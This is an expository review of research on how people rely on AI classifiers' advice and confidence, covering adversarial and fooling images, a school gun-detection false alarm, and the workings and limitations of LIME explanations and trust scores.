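| Advice | Rejected, animals | Rejected, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Wrong, no warning sign | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong, with a warning sign | 28.4% | 40.6% |

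Participants could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed most of the bad advice. On the questions with wrong advice, people who saw the advice answered 21.9% of the animal questions and 35.4% of the crowd questions correctly, compared with 58% and 71.4% for people who didn't see it.

Many participants relied too much on the advice, but their general trust in the model was reasonable. Correct advice raised accuracy to about 90% on both tasks. If 80% of the advice had been right, which is within the range of these networks' real accuracy, participants behaving the same way would have scored about 77% on animals and 79% on crowds, compared with 58.7% and 71.9% without advice.

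This defence is weaker for animals to which the network gave low and nearly equal probabilities, because a participant who knew those probabilities had little reason to prefer the network's answer to her own. The 28.4% in the table doesn't measure how well people use the probabilities, because it includes participants who never saw them. Suresh and colleagues also found that people who had watched the video about the prediction followed advice more often than people who hadn't. They did so even when the advice was wrong and the video showed very low probabilities, although in those cases the difference could be due to chance.

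On the animal questions with low probabilities, people who had scored well on a test of maths and logic rejected the advice more often after watching the video, while people who had scored poorly rejected it less often. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the five groups (p = 0.04), so this is weak evidence that mathematical knowledge matters. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have been less careful than people with money at stake.

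### Advice about unfamiliar cases

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested models' advice to people on kinds of cases that were missing from the training data. In three tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what a person's profession was, based on a short biography. The researchers trained the models for the first two tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then used them on younger defendants too. They trained the model for the third task only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

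Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Half of them saw the model's predictions, but nobody saw its confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the models and of people working without them.

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
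| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the two tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often when the defendant was young. In the task about release before trial, they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

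Their results don't establish this, because the same drop occurred among people who never saw the model's predictions and so can't have been reacting to them. Those people's own judgments matched the model's less often for young defendants. People who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones about young defendants more often than people who had no help did. The advice pulled people towards the model's mistakes even for this group, where the model was barely better than a coin toss.

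With biographies, participants agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues think that people relied on the model because a short text left them unsure. Relying on it was reasonable, because the model was still more accurate than people were alone, though by less than on the familiar cases.

An explicit warning may work better than leaving people to notice unfamiliar cases themselves. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park and colleagues (2021) turned a measure of how much an input differs from the training data into a score that users of medical software could read. In their user study, the score helped participants rely only on high-scoring results and disregard the rest. This also suggests that people take such a score at face value, so they could be misled when the detector is wrong. Some detectors,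 for example, rate a blank image as highly familiar.

### When a glance at the input is enough

In all these experiments, people had some reason to want advice, because the right answer wasn't obvious. But if an app labels a rubbish input, such as a screen of static, as a "robin" with 99.9% confidence, anyone who looks at the screen will probably conclude that the app is broken. A confident label on static may therefore do less harm than a confident "jaguar" on a photograph of a leopard, a mistake many people couldn't correct.

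This protection works only if somebody looks at what the classifier received. Nobody looks when a program sorts a million photographs overnight and passes the labels to another program. A user may also have seen the original but not the model's input. For example, a patient whose upload failed doesn't know that the model is describing a scan it never received, as models did in the *Mirage* tests.

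Adversarial examples weaken the protection in another way, because the altered image looks normal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a person who notices something may dismiss it as an innocuous imaging artifact. A person who sees a panda labeled "gibbon" can still reject the label, because she knows what a panda looks like. But most people can't tell when a mole is wrongly labeled "benign", and nothing about the picture gives them a reason to doubt it.

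Recognizing rubbish inputs can also take expertise, because they don't always look like static. Most people would notice a cat in place of a chest X-ray, but fewer would notice an X-ray of the wrong part of the body or a microscope slide of the wrong tissue. The users who most need a classifier's help are often the least able to recognize such inputs.

### Guessing the label of a fooling image

Some fooling images also look less like rubbish once a person has heard the label. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments in which people tried to match either such images or adversarial examples with the labels a machine had given them. Most of the experiments had about 200 participants, and several used 48 of the patterned images Nguyen and colleagues had evolved.

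When participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from another image, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they chose among all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the machine more often than chance. This rose to 90% when the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. Even with images that looked like television static, 81% of participants matched the machine more often than chance.

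Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people rather than images. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this method, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed at random.

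Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed. With 48 labels, this was about 10%, or 5 of the 48 images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the images. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 images, while a few others, such as the evolved chain-link fence, do look like their labels. Most people can do slightly better than chance at this task.

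They then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, participants chose among four labels, including the network's, for each of ten patterned images. When the other three labels were random, participants picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three were objects that shared some visible feature with the image, they picked it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. One image showed a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. To a person, it could equally be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People seem to use colour and shape to rule out some labels, but these features don't lead them to a single class as they do the network.

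Participants did no better than chance with the static images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for MNIST. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images that fooled two ImageNet networks, and asked people which of three images contained a given object. People again performed at chance, and did not do significantly better on any single image.

Neither study tested whether people believe the labels. People can guess how a machine would label an image without agreeing with the label, and the participants had to pick one of the options, as a softmax classifier must, with no way to answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, which nobody mistakes for a real dog. To find out whether fooling images mislead people, researchers would have to show them the image with its label and confidence, and let them reject the label. An orange curve labelled "volcano"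 would probably fool more people than static labelled "robin", because the label fits something they can see.

Subtle adversarial changes can also slightly affect people's judgments. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds. When the change pushed a picture of a cat towards "dog", people were a little more likely to answer "dog", and their accuracy dropped by less than 10%.

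### Confidence expressed in words

Chatbots usually convey confidence through wording rather than a number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a language model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People's judgments were much less well calibrated than the model's own confidence, for every model tested and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

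On the multiple-choice questions, most of this error came from participants overestimating the model, often by giving high ratings to answers on questions where it did poorly. The models were also overconfident on these questions, but less so than the people who read their explanations. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

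Better wording can help because people respond to it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) summarizes two recent experiments in which people relied on a model more when it seemed more confident. Expressions of uncertainty could improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy when they were reliable, but reliability is hard to achieve. Among the newer models that judged whether portraits were AI-generated, even one whose average stated confidence matched its accuracy was only slightly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

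*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer answers that sound certain, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to hedge less. It also argues that researchers should measure what people do with a model's answers, because checking whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy is often not enough to reveal the risk of overreliance.

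A more detailed display of uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three levels of detail in a large experiment where people made decisions with a language model's help. The displays marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or pieces of words), for the relations stated in an answer, or for the answer as a whole. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. The two coarser displays made people less confident in their own final answers.

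The display of uncertain relations also led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They reported relying more on the AI, though they didn't agree with it more often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Similarly, the extra information about the model in Suresh and colleagues' videos mostly led people to follow the model more. In both experiments, information that could have helped people question the AI seems to have reassured some of them instead.

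### A false alarm at a school

On 20 October 2025, police officers, many with guns drawn, detained four students at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system called Omnilert reported a possible gun. One of the students, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of Doritos.

The system searches images from about 9,500 school cameras. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. School officials said the principal didn't know about the cancellation.

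This was an ordinary false alarm. The camera showed a real student holding a real object, the correct answer was "no gun", and nobody had altered the scene to fool the system. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that a state inspector general attributed the error to the position and movement of the student's hand, whereas the company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

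It is unclear whether the system's confidence misled anyone. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The court has not ruled on the allegations, and no published account describes the principal or the police as acting because of that number. The students' lawyer told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that the case is about how "human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment".

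The record partly supports the lawyer's view. The principal watched the video and enlarged the image, but still reported the alert. Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image before forwarding it, and a spokesperson told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that it closely resembled a gun. The three safety officials, however, promptly rejected the alert. The armed response still happened because the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert more than ten minutes later. The inspector general found that zooming in on the image on a phone could cause a user to miss the text message about the cancellation.

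Even a detector that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alarms when guns are rare. Suppose it checks a million images of people, only one of which shows a gun, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. If each alert had 90% confidence, a school principal who read that as a 90% chance of a gun would be badly wrong, even though none of the images was rubbish or adversarial.

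The school district's real numbers are less clear. The Banner reported that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the others may still have been correct, since an alert about a police officer's holstered gun, for example, would be correct but need no response. Either way, the low rate means staff had learned from experience that an alert seldom signals an emergency. This may help them reject false alarms, but it could also make them slower to act on a real one.

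## Checking a prediction with a local linear explanation

A confidence of 90% doesn't show whether a gun detector reacted to the shape of a student's hand, the bag in it or the light on the bag. Someone who knew the reason could judge whether it was a good one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction. The explanation is local because it covers only inputs similar to the one in question. The method is model-agnostic because it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. A program can act on the trust score, but a LIME explanation is useful only if a person reads it and knows enough about the subject to judge it.

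### From an input to a list of weights

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize. For text, these are the distinct words, even if the classifier works with embeddings. For an image, they are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, called superpixels. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the list for the original input contains only ones.

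LIME then makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the public software does this for text. It chooses how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 copies. For images, LIME turns the removed patches grey. With either kind of input, LIME runs the classifier on every copy z and records f(z), the probability of the class being explained.

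Copies close to the original input x count for more. The weight of a copy is

π_x(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With the software's default settings for text, a copy that has lost a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98. One that has lost half of them gets 0.50, and one that has lost three-quarters gets 0.14.

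Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs. If z′ is the list of ones and zeros for copy z, the model is

g(z′) = b + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

Each w is the weight of one part, and the intercept b is the estimated probability when every part is missing. The weighted loss measures how badly g matches the classifier near the original input:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

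LIME chooses the g that minimizes L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, the penalty is zero if at most K parts have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, so an explanation lists at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected parts by least squares.

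The 2016 paper leaves the intercept, b, out of its formula. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) call this a mistake because they found that the software does fit an intercept.

### A worked example with two words

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "Atheism" and "Christianity", and a message contains the words "Posting" and "church". If we ignore all other words, LIME can make only four versions of the message.

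| Words present | Probability of "Atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "church" | 0.80 |
| "Posting" | 0.90 |
| "church" | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

An intercept of 0.30, a weight of +0.60 for "Posting" and a weight of −0.10 for "church" match all four probabilities exactly. For the original message, 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.80. The explanation would show that the classifier predicts "Atheism" because of "Posting" and despite "church".

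A reader may know that "Posting" comes from the message's header and has nothing to do with atheism. If she discounts it, the probability of atheism falls to 0.20 and the prediction changes to "Christianity". She has a good reason to distrust the original prediction, but not necessarily to believe the new one, which comes from the same classifier.

Now suppose that the probability is 0.9 when both words are present and 0.1 otherwise. No linear model can match this, because in a linear model removing "Posting" always has the same effect. Here it lowers the probability by 0.8 if "church" is present and by nothing if "church" is absent. With all four versions weighted equally, the best fit has an intercept of −0.1 and a weight of +0.4 for each word. It predicts 0.7 with both words, 0.3 with one and −0.1 with neither, so it is off by 0.2 on every version. A reader would think that each word provides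 half of the evidence, but neither raises the probability without the other.

LIME can report how well the linear model fits, usually as R², the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. R² is 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

The problem gets worse as more parts depend on one another. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) examined a classifier that looks for a single shape. When the shape was split among p patches, each patch got a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). With two patches, each weight is 0.5, in line with the two-word case. With five, each is only about 0.06, although removing any one patch would stop the classifier from finding the shape.

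### Choosing examples to judge a whole model

A reader can't learn much about a whole model from one explanation, and doesn't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore devised SP-LIME, which picks a small number of inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features. "SP" stands for "submodular pick", after a mathematical property of the selection problem.

SP-LIME explains every input in a collection and puts the sizes of the weights, ignoring signs, in a table W with one row per input and one column per word. The importance of word j is

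I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

A set of inputs covers a word if the word has a non-zero weight in at least one of their explanations. The value of the set is the total importance of the words it covers.

For example, suppose the explanations for two messages contain "Posting" and "Host", a third contains only "Posting", and a fourth contains only "church", with every weight equal to 1. The importance of "Posting" is √3, or 1.73, that of "Host" is 1.41, and that of "church" is 1. A user who has time for two messages should read one of the first two, which covers words with a total importance of 3.15, and then the fourth, which adds 1. Reading the other of the first two instead would add no coverage, because its explanation contains the same words.

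Finding the best set is hard for large collections, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the input that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. The method suits text because the same word can appear in many messages, whereas a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left the question of how to choose images to future work.

### Simulated users

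Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on reviews of books and DVDs, using programs in place of people. To check whether the explanations were accurate, they trained classifiers simple enough to read directly, which used at most 10 words for any review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the classifier used.

"Why Should I Trust You?" then tested whether explanations help a user decide which predictions to trust. It labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy features in the explanation, as in the two-word example, and rejected the prediction if the class changed. LIME gave better results than three other methods for all four types of classifier tested. The comparison somewhat favours LIME, because two of the other methods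 don't provide weights, so their simulated users rejected every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature. The simulation also assumes that users know which features are untrustworthy, which may be the hardest part for real people.

In a third test, a simulated user chose between two classifiers based on explanations of their predictions. The data included ten artificial features that were more common in one class during training and validation but equally common in both classes in the final test. The classifiers in each pair differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 in test accuracy. The user picked the one that relied less on the artificial features that had appeared in the explanations. SP-LIME led to the better choice most often, and its advantage over randomly chosen explanations was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

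### A classifier that learned the headers

The atheism and Christianity example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on the messages from two of the groups, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that some of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

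To test the classifier on other data, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy, held-out messages | Accuracy, new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared only accuracy on held-out messages would choose the original classifier, even though it did little better than chance on the new pages.

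Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most workers chose the better one, and they did best with SP-LIME. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would have done with only the messages and predictions. But the researchers cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on 20 Newsgroups without noticing the problem.

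Other workers, who were not experts in machine learning and never saw the web pages, improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each marked words in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of them. In each of the next two rounds, five new people worked on each classifier from the previous round, which produced 250 classifiers by the end. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with messages selected by SP-LIME than with messages selected at random. One chain of three people took about 11 minutes.

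### Huskies, wolves and snow

In a well-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

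| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have changed their minds just because someone asked again. This probably doesn't account for the rise from 12 to 25, since the explanations highlighted the snow directly.

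The flaw was also easy to recognize once highlighted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that earlier successes relied on knowing the misleading feature in advance, and that finding one nobody suspects is much harder. A doctor might not realize that a slight brightness difference between two hospitals' scanners was influencing a diagnosis.

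Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that highlighting a flaw doesn't always lead people to reject the model. They trained a network on images in which every bird was against the sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. LIME and most other explanation methods highlighted the backgrounds. In a separate study, which used three gradient-based methods but not LIME, 54 people saw explanations of several dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling each one. The median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. People rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

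### Unstable weights and unnatural copies

Because LIME removes parts at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features and six regions, with three features determining the correct class in each region. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region. The three features it ranked highest varied from run to run. In some regions, they were mostly the features that separated the regions from one another, rather than those that mattered within the region. For one input, making the neighbourhood a tenth as wide recovered the expected features. However, the expected features come from the rule that generated the data, and the forest may have learned a slightly different rule, so some of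 the mismatches may not be errors in LIME's explanations.

More copies make the results more stable. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights for text settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Praher and colleagues found that 8,192 copies were enough for audio clips divided into 20 parts.

But using more copies doesn't help users choose the neighbourhood. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction in a narrow neighbourhood and for it in a wider one. Both results can be correct, because a word may have one effect when most of the text is present and another when most of it is missing. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, so users generally see the result for the default setting.

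LIME has a further problem with tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that it divides each feature into ranges, four by default, and that the explanation depends only on which range each value falls into. If a boundary for income lies at $40,000, loan applicants who earn $39,900 and $40,100 could get completely different explanations. But they also proved that if the classifier's output is a linear function of the features, LIME's weights are proportional to the true ones, and features that the classifier ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

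The altered copies often look unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with half its patches greyed out or a review missing every other word. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) points out that many of LIME's copies are out-of-distribution. LIME therefore explains a prediction on an ordinary input partly from the classifier's behaviour on unusual ones, where its outputs may be arbitrary. A developer can also build a classifier that discriminates on real inputs but whose LIME explanations look innocuous.

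Some reasons for a prediction can't be expressed as a list of parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no patch explains the prediction better than any other.

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to address these problems. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort the variants by the problem they address and note that solving one problem can worsen another. For example, methods that make explanations more stable may take longer to run. In 2016, LIME already took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction by the image network Inception.

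### Explaining an adversarial mistake

An adversarial example gives researchers a rare chance to check an explanation, because they know what they changed. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) made 608 adversarial examples from 112 of their own photographs. In each one, they altered a single region until Inception classified the picture as a wolf spider. They then compared the altered region with the areas that LIME and two gradient-based methods highlighted. LIME had the best average rank of the three methods, at 1.36, compared with 2.06 and 2.58 for the others.

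All three methods were clearly better than choosing pixels at random, but ranks don't show how much of the altered region a user would have found. The test also suits LIME, which highlights whole patches, because each attack changed only one region, whereas ordinary attacks can change every pixel.

Praher and colleagues got worse results with a network that detects singing in music. They divided each clip's spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, into 20 segments. When they drew visible shapes on the spectrogram to fool the network, LIME highlighted the shapes. LIME was much less reliable when they used subtle adversarial changes.

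One test applied the adversarial change to the original clip only in the three segments that LIME ranked highest. If these segments explained the mistake, the partial change should also have fooled the network, but it did so for only 21% to 53% of clips, depending on the attack and on whether the clip contained singing. Another test used clips for which changing one segment was enough to cause the mistake. LIME ranked that segment highest less than half the time. Its fidelity score, R², was only slightly higher on average when LIME found the right segment, so a user couldn't have used the score to tell good explanations from bad ones.

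These tests may partly require something that LIME doesn't measure. When LIME removes a segment, it removes both the adversarial change and the original sound, so its weights reflect their combined effect. The same would be true of a panda image altered so that a classifier labels it "gibbon". LIME might highlight the panda's face, but it might also do so if the classifier had correctly labeled the image "panda", so the explanation would give no particular reason to suspect an attack.

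### Explaining a prediction about rubbish

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on pictures of clothing, which are rubbish inputs to a classifier trained on handwritten digits or on birds and dogs. They compared LIME's explanations for these two classifiers with its explanations for a classifier trained on clothing. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the digit classifier's explanations scored 0.46 and the bird and dog classifier's scored 0.72. But LIME's rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated (correlations of −0.01 and 0.18). An explanation from the wrong classifier can therefore look fairly similar to one from the right classifier, and a user who sees only the wrong one may not notice anything odd.

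None of these experiments used static or nearly blank images, but LIME's steps suggest what would happen. If a classifier labeled static as a robin, LIME would highlight the patches that most raised the probability of "robin". A person would see no bird in those patches, but she could have seen that from the image itself. The explanation is more useful if she never sees the original input, because it might reveal that the input was static, or a picture of a cat instead of a chest X-ray.

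The nearly blank images made by SPOOF would probably be harder to explain. If their scattered dots work only in combination, each patch may get a small weight. The result would also depend on how the software removes a patch. If it fills the patch with grey, the grey square changes a black image much more than the missing dots do, so the weights might mostly reflect the classifier's response to grey squares.

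LIME may be more informative when a classifier ignores its input. One of the medical models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested gave the same answers when they replaced the X-rays with noise or a picture of a cat. If its probability of "yes" also stayed near 1 whichever parts of the image LIME removed, LIME's weights would all be close to zero and the intercept would be close to 1. A user who saw this would know that the answer didn't depend on the picture.

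Other explanations could make a rubbish input more convincing. For the evolved image of a baseball, LIME would presumably highlight the red stitching, which sounds like a sensible reason to answer "baseball". Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar effect on an ordinary photograph of an acoustic guitar, which Inception labelled an electric guitar with a probability of 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they say this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its answer is wrong. It may be reasonable to trust the model more, since the mistake is understandable, but not to trust this prediction more.

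### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. The team included Ribeiro, LIME's first author. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. LIME highlighted words in the reviews, and an expert wrote the explanations for the logic questions.

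On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by an expert also did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews, so LIME's inaccuracies are probably not the main reason the explanations didn't help.

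The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people were 5% more accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less.

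*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people check an answer if checking is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path passed through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

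The highlighted path reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, but not in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. The smaller mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are hard to follow and didn't reduce overreliance at any size. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

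A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether the answer is right. LIME's weights show only which parts of the input affected the prediction. This is enough to expose a bad reason, such as "Posting" or snow, but highlighted words in a beer review don't show whether the review is positive. A person has to read the review to find out, which takes about as much effort as doing the task without the AI.

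Newer experiments without LIME point to the same difficulty. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that with written explanations, people followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9%. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their decisions improved overall, mainly because most of the advice was right and they followed more of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

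The type of explanation matters too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier income-prediction experiment in which feature-based explanations, like LIME's, tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites other studies in which explanations reduced overreliance, and calls the evidence mixed.

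Differences between users may explain some of the disagreement. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion when it differed from their first choice.

| Explanation and user | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
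| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text persuaded inexperienced users almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced users were more selective with text, but with bar charts they switched to wrong suggestions slightly more often than to right ones.

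## Checking a prediction against nearby training data

A LIME explanation needs a reader who can recognize a bad reason. A program can check every prediction without a reader by finding the training examples most similar to the new input and seeing whether they have the predicted label. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" but the most similar training photographs all show huskies, the prediction is suspect, however confident the classifier is. This check requires the labelled training data and a way to measure similarity, which causes most of the difficulties.

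### The trust score

The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the new input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. A single mislabelled or odd training example could distort these distances, so the method first discards the fraction α of each class's points that have the fewest close neighbours.

For each point x in a class of n training points, let r_k(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains k points of the class, counting x itself. A large radius means that x is isolated. The method finds the smallest ε for which at most αn points have a radius above ε, and keeps the set

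H = {x : r_k(x) ≤ ε}

This is the high-density set of the class. The classifier plays no part in choosing it.

Now let h(x) be the class that the classifier predicts for a new input x, and let c be the nearest of the other classes. The trust score is

ξ(h, x) = d(x, H_c) / d(x, H_h(x))

where d is the distance from x to the closest point of a set. If the score is above 1, the predicted class is the nearest one. If it is below 1, another class is nearer, and a classifier that simply copied the label of the nearest remaining training point would have given a different answer.

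Suppose class A consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and an outlier at (4, 4), and class B consists of (5, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 6). A classifier assigns the new point (4, 5) to A. The outlier and the nearest point of B are both at distance 1 from the new point, so the score without filtering is 1, which doesn't indicate a problem with the prediction.

With k = 2, each point's radius is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the same class. The radius is 1 for the three clustered points of A and 5 for the outlier. With α = 0.25, the method may discard one of A's four points, so it sets ε to 1 and discards the outlier. It discards nothing from B, because a quarter of three points is less than one. The nearest remaining point of A is (0, 1), at a distance of 5.66, so the score falls to 1/5.66, or about 0.18. If the classifier had predicted B instead, the score would have been 5.66.

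Jiang and colleagues used k = 10 and chose α for each dataset by trying several values on the training data. They report that the results weren't very sensitive to k or α.

### Nearest-neighbour and kernel density estimates

The filter relies on a k-nearest-neighbour estimate of density, which is easy to confuse with a kernel density estimate. For n points in D dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimate is

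f_k(x) = k / (n × v_D × r_k(x)^D)

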